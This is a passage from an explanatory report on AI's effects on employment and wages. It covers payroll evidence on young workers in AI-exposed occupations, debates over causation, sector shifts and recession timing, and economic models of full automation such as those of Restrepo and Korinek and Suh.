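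The example describes a near-future factory. Zhang cites a survey of AI agents in industrial automation in which 75 percent of the systems were at intermediate stages of development and only 9.1 percent came with evidence oriented toward deployment. Zhang claims that this type of technology is suited to taking over coordination, not that it has already done so.

The argument overstates the role of factory coordinators in the earlier shift, because most of the work that replaced factory jobs was outside manufacturing. Losing factory planning jobs would not, by itself, prevent job growth in other sectors, which was the main way the economy adjusted last time.

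Zhang's argument is more worrying if it extends beyond factories. Hospitals, banks and retailers also employ people to interpret requests, assign work and sort out problems. An AI system that could reschedule a factory's work after a breakdown might also reschedule operating rooms. Expanding industries would then hire fewer coordinators than they once would have.

Mazeika and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. When electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. AI with general mental abilities could learn the new work too. This is a serious objection to counting on new occupations to replace lost jobs, but it is strongest for jobs done entirely on a computer, since learning to plan a care home's schedule wouldn't enable an AI to bathe the residents.

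Pay is also at risk. Zhang draws on research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation tends to target tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Factory coordinators do this kind of work, because much of their value lies in knowing one company's machines, suppliers and customers. If AI learned enough about these to replace them, they would have trouble selling their knowledge to another employer, as the displaced Pennsylvania workers did.

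### Checking, deciding and setting goals

The usual reply is that people will move up to supervising AI. Zhang partly agrees and expects coordinators to set objectives, handle unusual cases and audit the agents' decisions. OpenAI's experience offers some support. Agents already do much of the routine research work there, but the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release new systems.

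Checking may be the least secure of these roles. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that AI agents failed in many cases because they couldn't notice and fix their own mistakes, which suggested a lasting need for human checkers. A year later, according to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on AI training runs, a much higher rate than for complex inference coding. Human checkers are most valuable where AI can't detect its own mistakes, and those cases are likely to become rarer and harder for people to spot too.

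Deciding what is worth doing looks safer from automation for now. It depends on judgment, it can take years to learn whether a decision was right, and METR's test of how well models design evaluations suggests that the best ones are only borderline at similar work. But the models improved noticeably within a year. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would work under human supervision.

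People could keep setting goals however capable AI becomes. Zhang argues that people should keep control of factories' objectives for accountability, whether or not AI could choose them well. Shareholders, patients and voters may also insist on deciding what they want. But a lasting role in setting goals doesn't guarantee paid work. A factory owner can tell AI agents to favor quality over speed without hiring anyone, and a company that once needed fifty planners might need only a few people to set priorities and answer for the results.

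## Payroll and hiring data since 2022: are jobs being recomposed?

Measuring what has happened to jobs requires payroll and hiring records, because employers don't always use AI for everything that tests show it can do. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, total US employment has held up, but companies have hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI. Health care has accounted for nearly all of the recent job growth. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the drop in hiring.

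### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client companies from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these companies employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compares how employment changed for workers of different ages.

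Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups after November 2022 and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's main figure combines these changes:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent

For every 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 890 by June 2026, compared with the 1,100 there would have been if those occupations had kept pace with the others.

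Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent even in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment has little effect on the total. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary the researchers published in August 2026, reports that the gap for young workers has widened.

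The gap comes from hiring. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed occupations. Layoffs would have increased departures in those occupations. When factories and telephone exchanges cut jobs, existing workers suffered the lasting losses, while younger people found work in growing industries. In occupations exposed to AI, by contrast, existing workers have mostly kept their jobs so far, and most of the harm has fallen on people looking for a first job.

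Base pay has changed much less than employment. For people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Starting pay for young workers had no clear link to exposure. But the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs.

### Why the estimate went from 16 percent to 19 percent

When interest rates rise, a company may cut hiring in every department. If companies like this employ many young programmers and analysts, employment in occupations exposed to AI will fall even if AI has no effect. To correct for this, the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares more and less exposed occupations within the same company at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole company equally. With this adjustment, employment of exposed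 workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed workers of the same age. An earlier version of the study gave a different figure.

The 19 percent figure doesn't include this adjustment, so the 3-point difference doesn't measure how much the gap grew. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the unadjusted measure because it requires no modeling choices. The adjusted estimates also changed when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations. Those estimates still point to a decline for young workers, but their precision depends on which companies the researchers include.

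### Did AI cause the gap?

Much of the argument is about timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and job postings started falling that year. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, consider the AI explanation flawed. Frank and colleagues also found that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, likewise notes that employment of the youngest software developers began falling in 2022, as an unusually tight labor market loosened.

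Records going back to 2018 support part of this objection. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT and only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came afterward and left relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 levels. The end of the boom explains why the decline began, but not why it continued for more than three years after that reversal.

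Interest rates don't fully explain the continued decline either. The gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 points. But their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software and consulting companies.

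A general hiring slowdown could also produce a gap without AI. Hiring and departures have fallen across the economy since 2022, which protects people who already have jobs and hurts those looking for a first one. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a slowdown would hit exposed workers aged 22 to 25 especially hard. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't usually require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, so the slowdown can't be the whole explanation.

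Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap shrank to 9. Which figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the adjustment removes a distortion and the smaller figure is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

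The most direct evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether people hand over a task or work on it with Claude. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of this kind of use. The effect shrank with age. Collaborative use had no clear link to young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

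The size of the gap nationally is much less certain, because ADP's customers are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health care and government, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. There is good evidence of a gap in the office industries, but 19 percent may be far too high for the whole country.

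According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other studies also show weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom beginning in 2022. A study of California unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees. If that spread, employers would be cutting existing office jobs as well as hiring less.

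### Which jobs are growing

The unemployment rate fell from 4.1 percent in October 2026 to 4.0 percent in November (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). It fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, not because more people found work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, while economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less.

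One economist Rainey quotes calls the report "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job already have one. That may be true, but the labor force has shrunk by a million people in a year. Some will have retired or left the country, and others may have given up looking for work.

Office industries have been losing jobs for more than three years. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) finds that combined employment in finance, information, and professional and business services peaked in April 2023. By June 2026 it had fallen by 2 percent, while employment in all other sectors had grown by 3.7 percent. These office industries added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade before the peak and have lost 19,000 a month since. Manufacturing kept adding jobs until 1979 even though its share of employment had been falling for decades, whereas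 office industries are currently losing both jobs and share.

The economist Gad Levanon argues that these industries have become more productive and are driving a productivity surge across the economy, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). If so, offices are beginning to keep producing with fewer workers, as factories did. AI may be only part of the reason, since Levanon also points to the standardization of office procedures, which began long before chatbots.

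The mix of jobs inside office industries is changing too. Fortune (2026) reports that administrative and support roles fell from 47.5 to 39.5 percent of their sector between 2020 and 2025, while skilled technical and scientific roles grew. Administrative and support roles include cleaners and security guards, so clerks probably account for only part of the decline.

Government counts of particular occupations are closer to what AI might affect. Post Labor Investing, an investors' news feed, summarizes a Bloomberg report on official figures for occupations where the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to have an impact. Employment across 17 of them fell 1.6 percent a year for two consecutive years, and customer service alone lost 130,000 jobs. The Bureau warned that its list was neither exhaustive nor definitive. Because it chose occupations it expected AI to affect, their decline is weak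 evidence about exposed work in general.

Health care has made up for these losses. *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), from the website AI, Work and the Economy, which is partly written by an AI model, calculates that health care and social assistance accounted for 107 percent of net job growth between August 2024 and August 2026. The figure exceeds 100 percent because governments cut 92,000 jobs over those two years, while other private employers added a net 1,000. In November, health care added 17,000 jobs, according to Rainey, while leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. When factory work declined, professional services, restaurants and hotels grew along with health care, so workers leaving offices now have fewer growing sectors to move into than factory workers did.

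The skilled trades, which people often recommend as a refuge from AI, have not grown steadily. Apricitas Economics found that employment in trades and industry had fallen 123,000 below its peak in early 2025. Construction added 8,000 jobs in November 2026, and manufacturing grew too. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing. If these jobs depend on building and equipping data centers, some may disappear when construction slows.

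AI is also creating some office work. Levanon estimates that 1.5 to 2 percent of knowledge workers hold jobs that would not exist without it, according to EconoTimes' *Essays Weigh AI’s Job Risks Against Worker Support and Creative Uses* (2026). That would be a substantial number of jobs for such a new technology, though the estimate depends heavily on which jobs one counts as created by AI.

### Are workers moving between these jobs?

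Health care has grown while office work has declined, but that doesn't show that anyone moved from one to the other. The new health care jobs may be in other cities and go to people who have never worked in an office.

In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how likely workers were to switch between more and less exposed occupations. This suggests that the divergence doesn't come from large numbers of young office workers leaving for safer jobs. But the data cover only people on the payrolls of the companies in the sample, so they leave out graduates who never get hired, go back to school or join a company outside the sample.

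Some missing workers may have found jobs at new businesses, which ADP's records cover poorly. Americans have been applying to start businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic. But startups built around AI tend to have smaller, more senior staffs, so they may not offer many entry-level jobs.

For people who do move, pay depends heavily on the sector they enter. In October 2026, average weekly pay was 29 percent lower in private education and health than in professional and business services. These averages cover everyone in each sector, so they are a poor guide to what a particular person would earn. A 23-year-old who becomes a nurse instead of a junior analyst might earn just as much, but one who becomes a home health aide would probably earn much less.

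A shift like this could lower workers' share of national income, although AI could also lower it without moving workers into different jobs. AI, Work and the Economy reports that an index of labor's share of business output has fallen by 3.3 points in a year, to its lowest level since records began in 1947. The index can't separate the effect of AI from high profits or rising prices.

### Why office losses might wait for a recession

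Levanon argues in *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't* (Labor Matters, 2026) that low unemployment may be a poor guide to the long-term effect of AI if companies put off layoffs until business is bad. A company that lays people off while sales are growing damages morale and its reputation, and loses people who know how things work. No company wants to be the first to announce large cuts. A recession makes savings urgent and gives managers an excuse to make changes that were already possible.

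Suppose an insurance company has 100 claims processors. AI makes it possible for 80 people to do the same work, but the company is growing and keeps everyone. Then a recession reduces the number of claims by 10 percent. The company would have needed 90 processors without AI but now needs only 72, so it lays off 28 people instead of 10, and unemployment rises sharply. When business recovers, the company hires back eight people, and the other 20 jobs never return.

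The writer Dror Poleg calls people in the position of the extra 20 processors "unfired". In *Are You Unhired or Unfired?* (Poleg, 2026), he also tries to count the "unhired", people companies would once have hired. He estimates that by the end of 2025, nine leading software companies had about 185,000 fewer employees than would be expected from their revenue and their hiring patterns before 2020. This estimate is rough at best, because revenue can also grow through higher prices or new products that need few staff.

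Levanon's main evidence is from manufacturing. According to EconoTimes, he calculates that 88 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 disappeared in two periods, from February 2001 to February 2004 and from November 2007 to February 2010. That is about 5 million jobs. The 88 percent is less striking given that the two periods cover 63 months, slightly more than half the decade, but factories still lost about 80,000 jobs a month during them, compared with about 12,000 a month in the rest of the decade.

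Import competition complicates this evidence. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so some of the jobs lost over the next two years would probably have gone even without a recession. Levanon's first period also continues for more than two years after that recession ended. In the argument's favor, Chinese imports kept growing between 2004 and 2007, when factory job losses had slowed, so something other than import growth must have affected the timing of the losses.

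Office clerks may be a better comparison. Labor Matters reports that office and administrative support occupations lost more than 2 million jobs during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, with much smaller losses in between. Employment in these occupations has never returned to its 2000 peak. Computers took over clerical tasks throughout this period, so the technology alone doesn't explain why the losses came in bursts.

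Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found a similar pattern in a wider range of jobs, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The share of Americans in routine jobs was stable during expansions and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years. If the next recession raised unemployment by three points and AI's effects followed this pattern, the occupations most affected by AI would lose an extra 12 percent of their jobs.

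Murat Tasci of JPMorgan bases his argument about AI on jobless recoveries, in which output recovers well before employment does. Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge* (2025) describes how companies have used recent recessions to automate work and reduce their long-term need for staff. This mainly hurt workers in routine jobs, and JPMorgan warns that AI could now do the same to office workers in nonroutine jobs. Ma (2025) reports that nonroutine office workers have for the first time become a larger share of the unemployed than people from nonroutine manual jobs. This is a weaker warning sign than it seems, because professional work has grown so much that its workers would make up more of the unemployed even if their risk of losing a job had stayed the same.

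### What would count against the recession argument

Recent office job losses fit poorly with a strict version of the argument. Office industries have shed jobs for more than three years without a recession. If those industries are also driving a productivity surge, as Levanon believes, then companies are already saving labor instead of waiting for a recession. Levanon does allow for some displacement in good times and expects the larger, more visible part to come later. Companies may be willing to stop hiring during an expansion but not to lay people off, which would fit the payroll records.

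Recessions reduce demand for many kinds of work, so a rise in office unemployment during the next one would not prove the argument right. The economist Guy Berger, in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), expects the business cycle to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment. Berger also expects AI to cause considerable disruption, but spread over years and probably decades, with different occupations changing rapidly at different times.

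The recovery would be a better test. Levanon and Tasci would probably be right about AI if office output returned to its earlier level but the jobs didn't, and exposed occupations recovered much less than others that had suffered a similar fall in demand. They would be wrong if companies rehired most of the people they had laid off once output returned. Economists might need several years after the recession to tell, since factory jobs kept disappearing for a year or two into past recoveries.

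NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) raises the possibility that a collapse in AI investment could itself help cause a recession, and that companies would respond by replacing more workers with AI. A collapse might slow data center construction and make AI more expensive to use. But companies could keep using the systems they already had, and they would have a strong reason to cut costs.

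This timing would hurt workers badly, because people laid off in recessions lose more of their earnings than people laid off at other times. Office workers who wanted to leave early, as better-paid factory workers did during the China shock, would be looking for a job when few employers were hiring.

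## Models of an economy in which AI can do all work

The payroll records cover a period when AI could do only part of most jobs. No country has had AI that could do all work, so economists use models to study that possibility. In most of these models, people keep working, but their pay may stop rising as the economy grows.

### When some tasks still need people

The precedent holds well in models where AI takes over only some tasks. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI would make it easier for European governments to pay for health care and education. Their model has a private sector and a public-service sector, each of which needs a range of essential tasks. Machines can do some of these, and only people can do the rest. Using EU data for 2023, they estimate that machines do about 54 percent of private-sector tasks and 22 percent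 of public-service tasks.

In the main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent and wages by 2.8 percent. Automation lowers businesses' costs, so they expand and need more people for the tasks machines can't do. The number of workers is fixed, so employers compete for them and wages rise. Public services become 1.5 percent more expensive, mostly because they rely more on labor, which now costs more, but their quantity still grows by about 11 percent if governments meet the demand.

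Owners of capital gain much more than workers. Capital income grows by 23 percent, and labor's share of income falls from about 52 to 47 percent. Labor's share has already fallen in the US, from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again while raising average wages, though wages could fall in some sectors.

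The wage gain also depends on businesses being able to get more machines. Bastani and colleagues assume that businesses can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed price. When they hold the amount of capital constant, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks while machines become more expensive. They suggest treating this result as the short run and the main scenario as the long run. Both scenarios assume full employment, so they can't show whether displaced workers would find jobs.

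This model keeps three of the four premises of the historical argument: machines take over tasks, production becomes cheaper, and people move to work that only they can do. It drops the fourth, that the scarce human ability is thinking, because people could move to any task that machines can't do.

If capital stayed available at the same price, wages would keep rising as automation spread. With Bastani and colleagues' starting values, their formula implies that wages would more than double by the time machines did 90 percent of private-sector tasks. But the formula divides by the share of tasks left to people, so it is undefined when that share reaches zero. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes the same divide in a different model, where output per worker always rises with automation, but wages rise only if AI complements workers and fall if it can replace them perfectly.

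### Restrepo's model of full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which in these models means AI able to do all economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo is the Yale economist who studied industrial robots with Daron Acemoglu, and since May 2025 has been on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. The model starts with an equation for each kind of work:

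work done = human labor + (compute ÷ compute needed per unit of work)

Compute means the computing resources that AI systems use. If it takes 5 units of compute to do what a billing clerk does in an hour, 50 units will do ten hours' worth of billing. Restrepo assumes that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, and that total compute grows without limit. The first assumption makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile.

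Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can keep growing only if people or machines do more and more bottleneck work, or if its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests that it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics. These examples are only illustrations, because the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

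Eventually, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. An invented economy of 20 people illustrates why. Each unit of output takes one unit of energy and one unit of care. A person can produce one unit of either. AI needs one unit of compute to produce a unit of energy and five to provide a unit of care.

At first, AI might produce only energy while all 20 people provide care. Once the economy has 20 units of energy, more energy is useless without more care, and there are no more people to provide it. Some of any additional compute then has to go into care, even though AI is relatively inefficient at it.

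| Stage | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: 10 people produce energy and 10 provide care | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| AI can produce only energy, and compute is plentiful | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| AI can do both, with 100 units of compute | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50% |
| AI can do both, with 900 units of compute | 166.7 | 16.7 | 10% |
| AI can do both, with 9,900 units of compute | 1,666.7 | 16.7 | 1% |

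The second row is a simplified version of the historical precedent. Machines take over one kind of work, people move to the other, and wages double. The third premise of the historical argument, that work can move to activities where human ability is still scarce, does not hold in Restrepo's model. In the last three rows, both people and AI provide care.

### Why compute sets a ceiling on wages

Once AI can do both kinds of work, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute they save. Each care worker in the example frees 5 units of compute. Producing one more unit of output takes 6 units of compute, 1 for energy and 5 for care, so each care worker adds five sixths of a unit of output and earns that as a wage. The wage stays the same however much compute the economy adds.

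In Restrepo's general version, output is:

output = value of a unit of compute × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

Before AGI, production needed both people and computers, so more computers could make each person's work more valuable. In this equation, the contributions of people and computers add together, so a new data center has no effect on a care worker's pay.

The cost of compute also limits pay for supplementary work. Suppose it would take $40 of compute to replace an hour of a potter's work. If potters charged more than $40 an hour, businesses would start using AI instead. According to Restrepo, some work is never automated because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using scarce compute.

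The labor share has a ceiling too:

labor share ≤ compute needed to replace all workers ÷ (total compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

In the example, replacing all 20 people would take 100 units of compute. When the economy has 100 units, labor's share is at most 100 ÷ 200, or 50 percent. With 9,900 units, it is at most 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 percent. Total wages are the same in both cases. Labor's share falls because total output is 50 times higher and the owners of compute receive all of the increase.

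The link between work and growth ends in the same way. If half of the 20 people stopped working, output would fall by 25 percent in the economy with 100 units of compute, but by only 0.5 percent in the one with 9,900. Restrepo's title means that even if everyone in the larger economy has a job, output would hardly fall if they all stopped working.

How soon the ceiling would matter depends on how much compute it takes to replace people. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain, and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the lowest estimate, 8 billion brains would have about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers, so workers could still receive nearly all income under the formula. The ceiling would become restrictive only after compute had grown enormously. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 calculations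 per second, which would make labor's share practically zero. But brain capacity is a crude measure of what it takes to automate a job, since AI may need far more or far less compute than a brain does.

In a version of Restrepo's model where AI does scientific research, wages can grow, although labor's share still tends to zero. New technology raises the value of everything that compute and workers produce. The output equation implies that wages then grow, but more slowly than output, because output also gains from the added compute.

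### Are workers better off than before?

Restrepo finds that total wages never fall below what they were before AGI. In the proof, a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces as people did before. The model has constant returns to scale, meaning that half as many people with half as many resources produce half as much, so the group would earn its old wages there. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so the move can't raise total output. The group's contribution to the AI economy must therefore be worth at least as much as its old wages.

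In the invented economy, total wages rise from 10 without AI to 20 when AI can produce only energy, then fall to 16.7 with AGI. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no compute, so the result doesn't rule out a loss for workers compared with today, when computers already do a great deal of work.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They also cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job, as happened to inventory clerks.

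Restrepo's result also applies to workers' total pay, not to each worker's pay. Surgeons' pay could fall sharply while cleaners' pay rose. The result assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce resources. If workers in the AI-free zone needed farmland or electricity, they would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo argues that the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources apart from compute would still rise, but people who own no land might not share in the increase.

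### The comparative-advantage objection

Some economists object that people can have well-paid jobs without being better than AI at anything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people and countries gain by specializing in the work for which they give up the least. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

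In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith argues that as long as compute is limited, people will do the work that would be the least valuable use of AI.

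The argument is sound for a given amount of compute, and Restrepo agrees that people would still have paid work. The disagreement is about what happens as compute grows. The human appointment is worth a fifth of the AI's, so replacing it takes a fifth of the compute an AI appointment uses. As long as that fifth could do $400 worth of engineering, nobody would use it to replace the doctor. But each additional engineering project is likely to be worth less than the one before. Once the compute for a full AI appointment can do only $1,000 worth of engineering, replacing the doctor means giving up $200 worth, and AI starts seeing patients. If the value of compute keeps falling, the doctor's pay falls with it.

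Restrepo adds that Ricardo's original theory of comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialize. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative prices. AI would be the large country. In the invented economy, people specialize in care, where they are relatively better, but AI produces both energy and care and determines what a care worker earns.

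Smith considers the objection that compute will become cheap, and replies that a richer society will always find more for AI to do, so the value of using compute elsewhere will rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, that value instead settles at a constant level because each additional unit of output takes the same amount of compute. Smith's claim fits better with the version of the model in which AI also does research and technology keeps improving. Even in that version, the claim would show only that wages can grow, not that workers keep their share of income.

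Comparative advantage also does not guarantee any particular level of income. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the principle shows both sides can gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that it ensures neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor wages above subsistence. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but their numbers fell because the land and labor needed to keep them were more valuable in other uses.

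Smith takes the example of horses seriously. People don't need computer chips to live, but they do need energy, and AI companies could bid up its price until many people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith therefore favors some limits on data centers. The argument began as a claim that workers could prosper alongside unlimited AI, but it depends on a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people.

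### When automation outruns capital

Wages can collapse well before AI can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks, and people do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks to produce anything.

Each new round of automation affects wages in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes them less scarce. Labor stays scarcer than capital only while:

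share of tasks automated < capital ÷ (capital + labor)

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, so labor stops being scarce when machines can do 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent, of tasks. Wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent. Some tasks still need people, but there are more than enough people to do them, so the remaining workers have to work alongside machines for the same return as the machines.

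More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. This differs from Bastani and colleagues' main scenario because capital takes time to build. Korinek and Suh simulated four possibilities.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever reaching all of them | Grow at about the same rate as output, roughly 2 percent a year |
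| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then slow progress on a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Faster automation can make wages grow faster, up to a point. If some tasks always remain for workers, Korinek and Suh's formulas and simulation values imply that long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow more slowly above that rate and stop growing above 18 percent. The exact rates depend on the assumption that the economy can grow by 18 percent a year after full automation, so they are not a guide to policy.

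The business-as-usual scenario keeps every premise about scarcity that the precedent depends on, but also requires investment to keep up. The two AGI scenarios remove the premise that some human ability stays scarce. In the burst scenario, human ability stops being scarce, then becomes scarce again as capital accumulates. Nine years is a long time for a worker, even if it is short for an economy. In the factory towns exposed to Chinese imports, many of the people who filled the new jobs had been children when the old ones disappeared.

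The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with Restrepo's finding that total wages are higher after AGI. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, so workers lose only what they gained from being scarce during partial automation. That loss could still be very large, because the simulations start with machines already doing 61 percent of tasks. With the values Korinek and Suh use, the wage after full automation is about 64 percent lower than at the start.

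Korinek and Suh also modeled the effects of slowing automation down. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would begin holding automation back after about 14 years. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of what it could have produced. At that point, letting AI do the work and paying people from the proceeds would be much cheaper, if governments could tax the owners of compute.

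### Gradual or sudden losses

Total wages after AGI matter less to someone in mid-career than how pay changes on the way there. Restrepo compares two extreme cases. In one, developers know how to automate a task before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. Businesses then automate the task gradually as compute accumulates, which gives workers time to move to other work. Workers' pay falls slowly while their task is being automated, but total wages rise throughout.

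In the other case, compute is plentiful and businesses are waiting for AI that can do the task. They adopt it as soon as it arrives, so employment in that task drops immediately, and pay can jump up or down. When AI becomes able to do the last task that a group of workers could do, their pay always drops, because they had been earning a premium for work that nothing else could do.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, since some tasks need far more compute than others and AI's abilities improve unevenly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the sudden case. He notes that construction workers on data center projects earn about 32 percent more than those on other projects, and takes this as a sign of the temporary premiums that Restrepo predicts. But demand for data centers would raise their pay even if AI had not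 automated anyone's work. The high cost of running coding agents suggests that compute also limits adoption in some places.

### Are the assumptions reasonable?

Restrepo assumes that competitive markets arrange production efficiently and that employers pay workers what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how income is divided. Workers might then get less than they contribute.

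Markets may also fail to choose the best mix of people and AI. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region's service companies, such as law firms and design studios. Each can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or replace much of the team with AI and pay for it by use. Teams earn a higher margin on each sale, but their salaries are due even when business is slow. The specialists spend much of their pay locally, so each company's payroll supports the others' sales. If most companies automate, local demand shrinks until none of the rest can afford a team.

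Under some conditions, the region can settle into either outcome. Every company would earn more if all of them kept their teams, but none can profitably rebuild a team alone. This model is a reason to doubt the second premise of the historical argument, that savings from automation become spending on other things people produce, because much of the money goes to an AI supplier outside the region. The result is more worrying for a town than for the United States as a whole, since American AI companies and their shareholders might spend the money elsewhere in the country, though they might also spend it on more computing.

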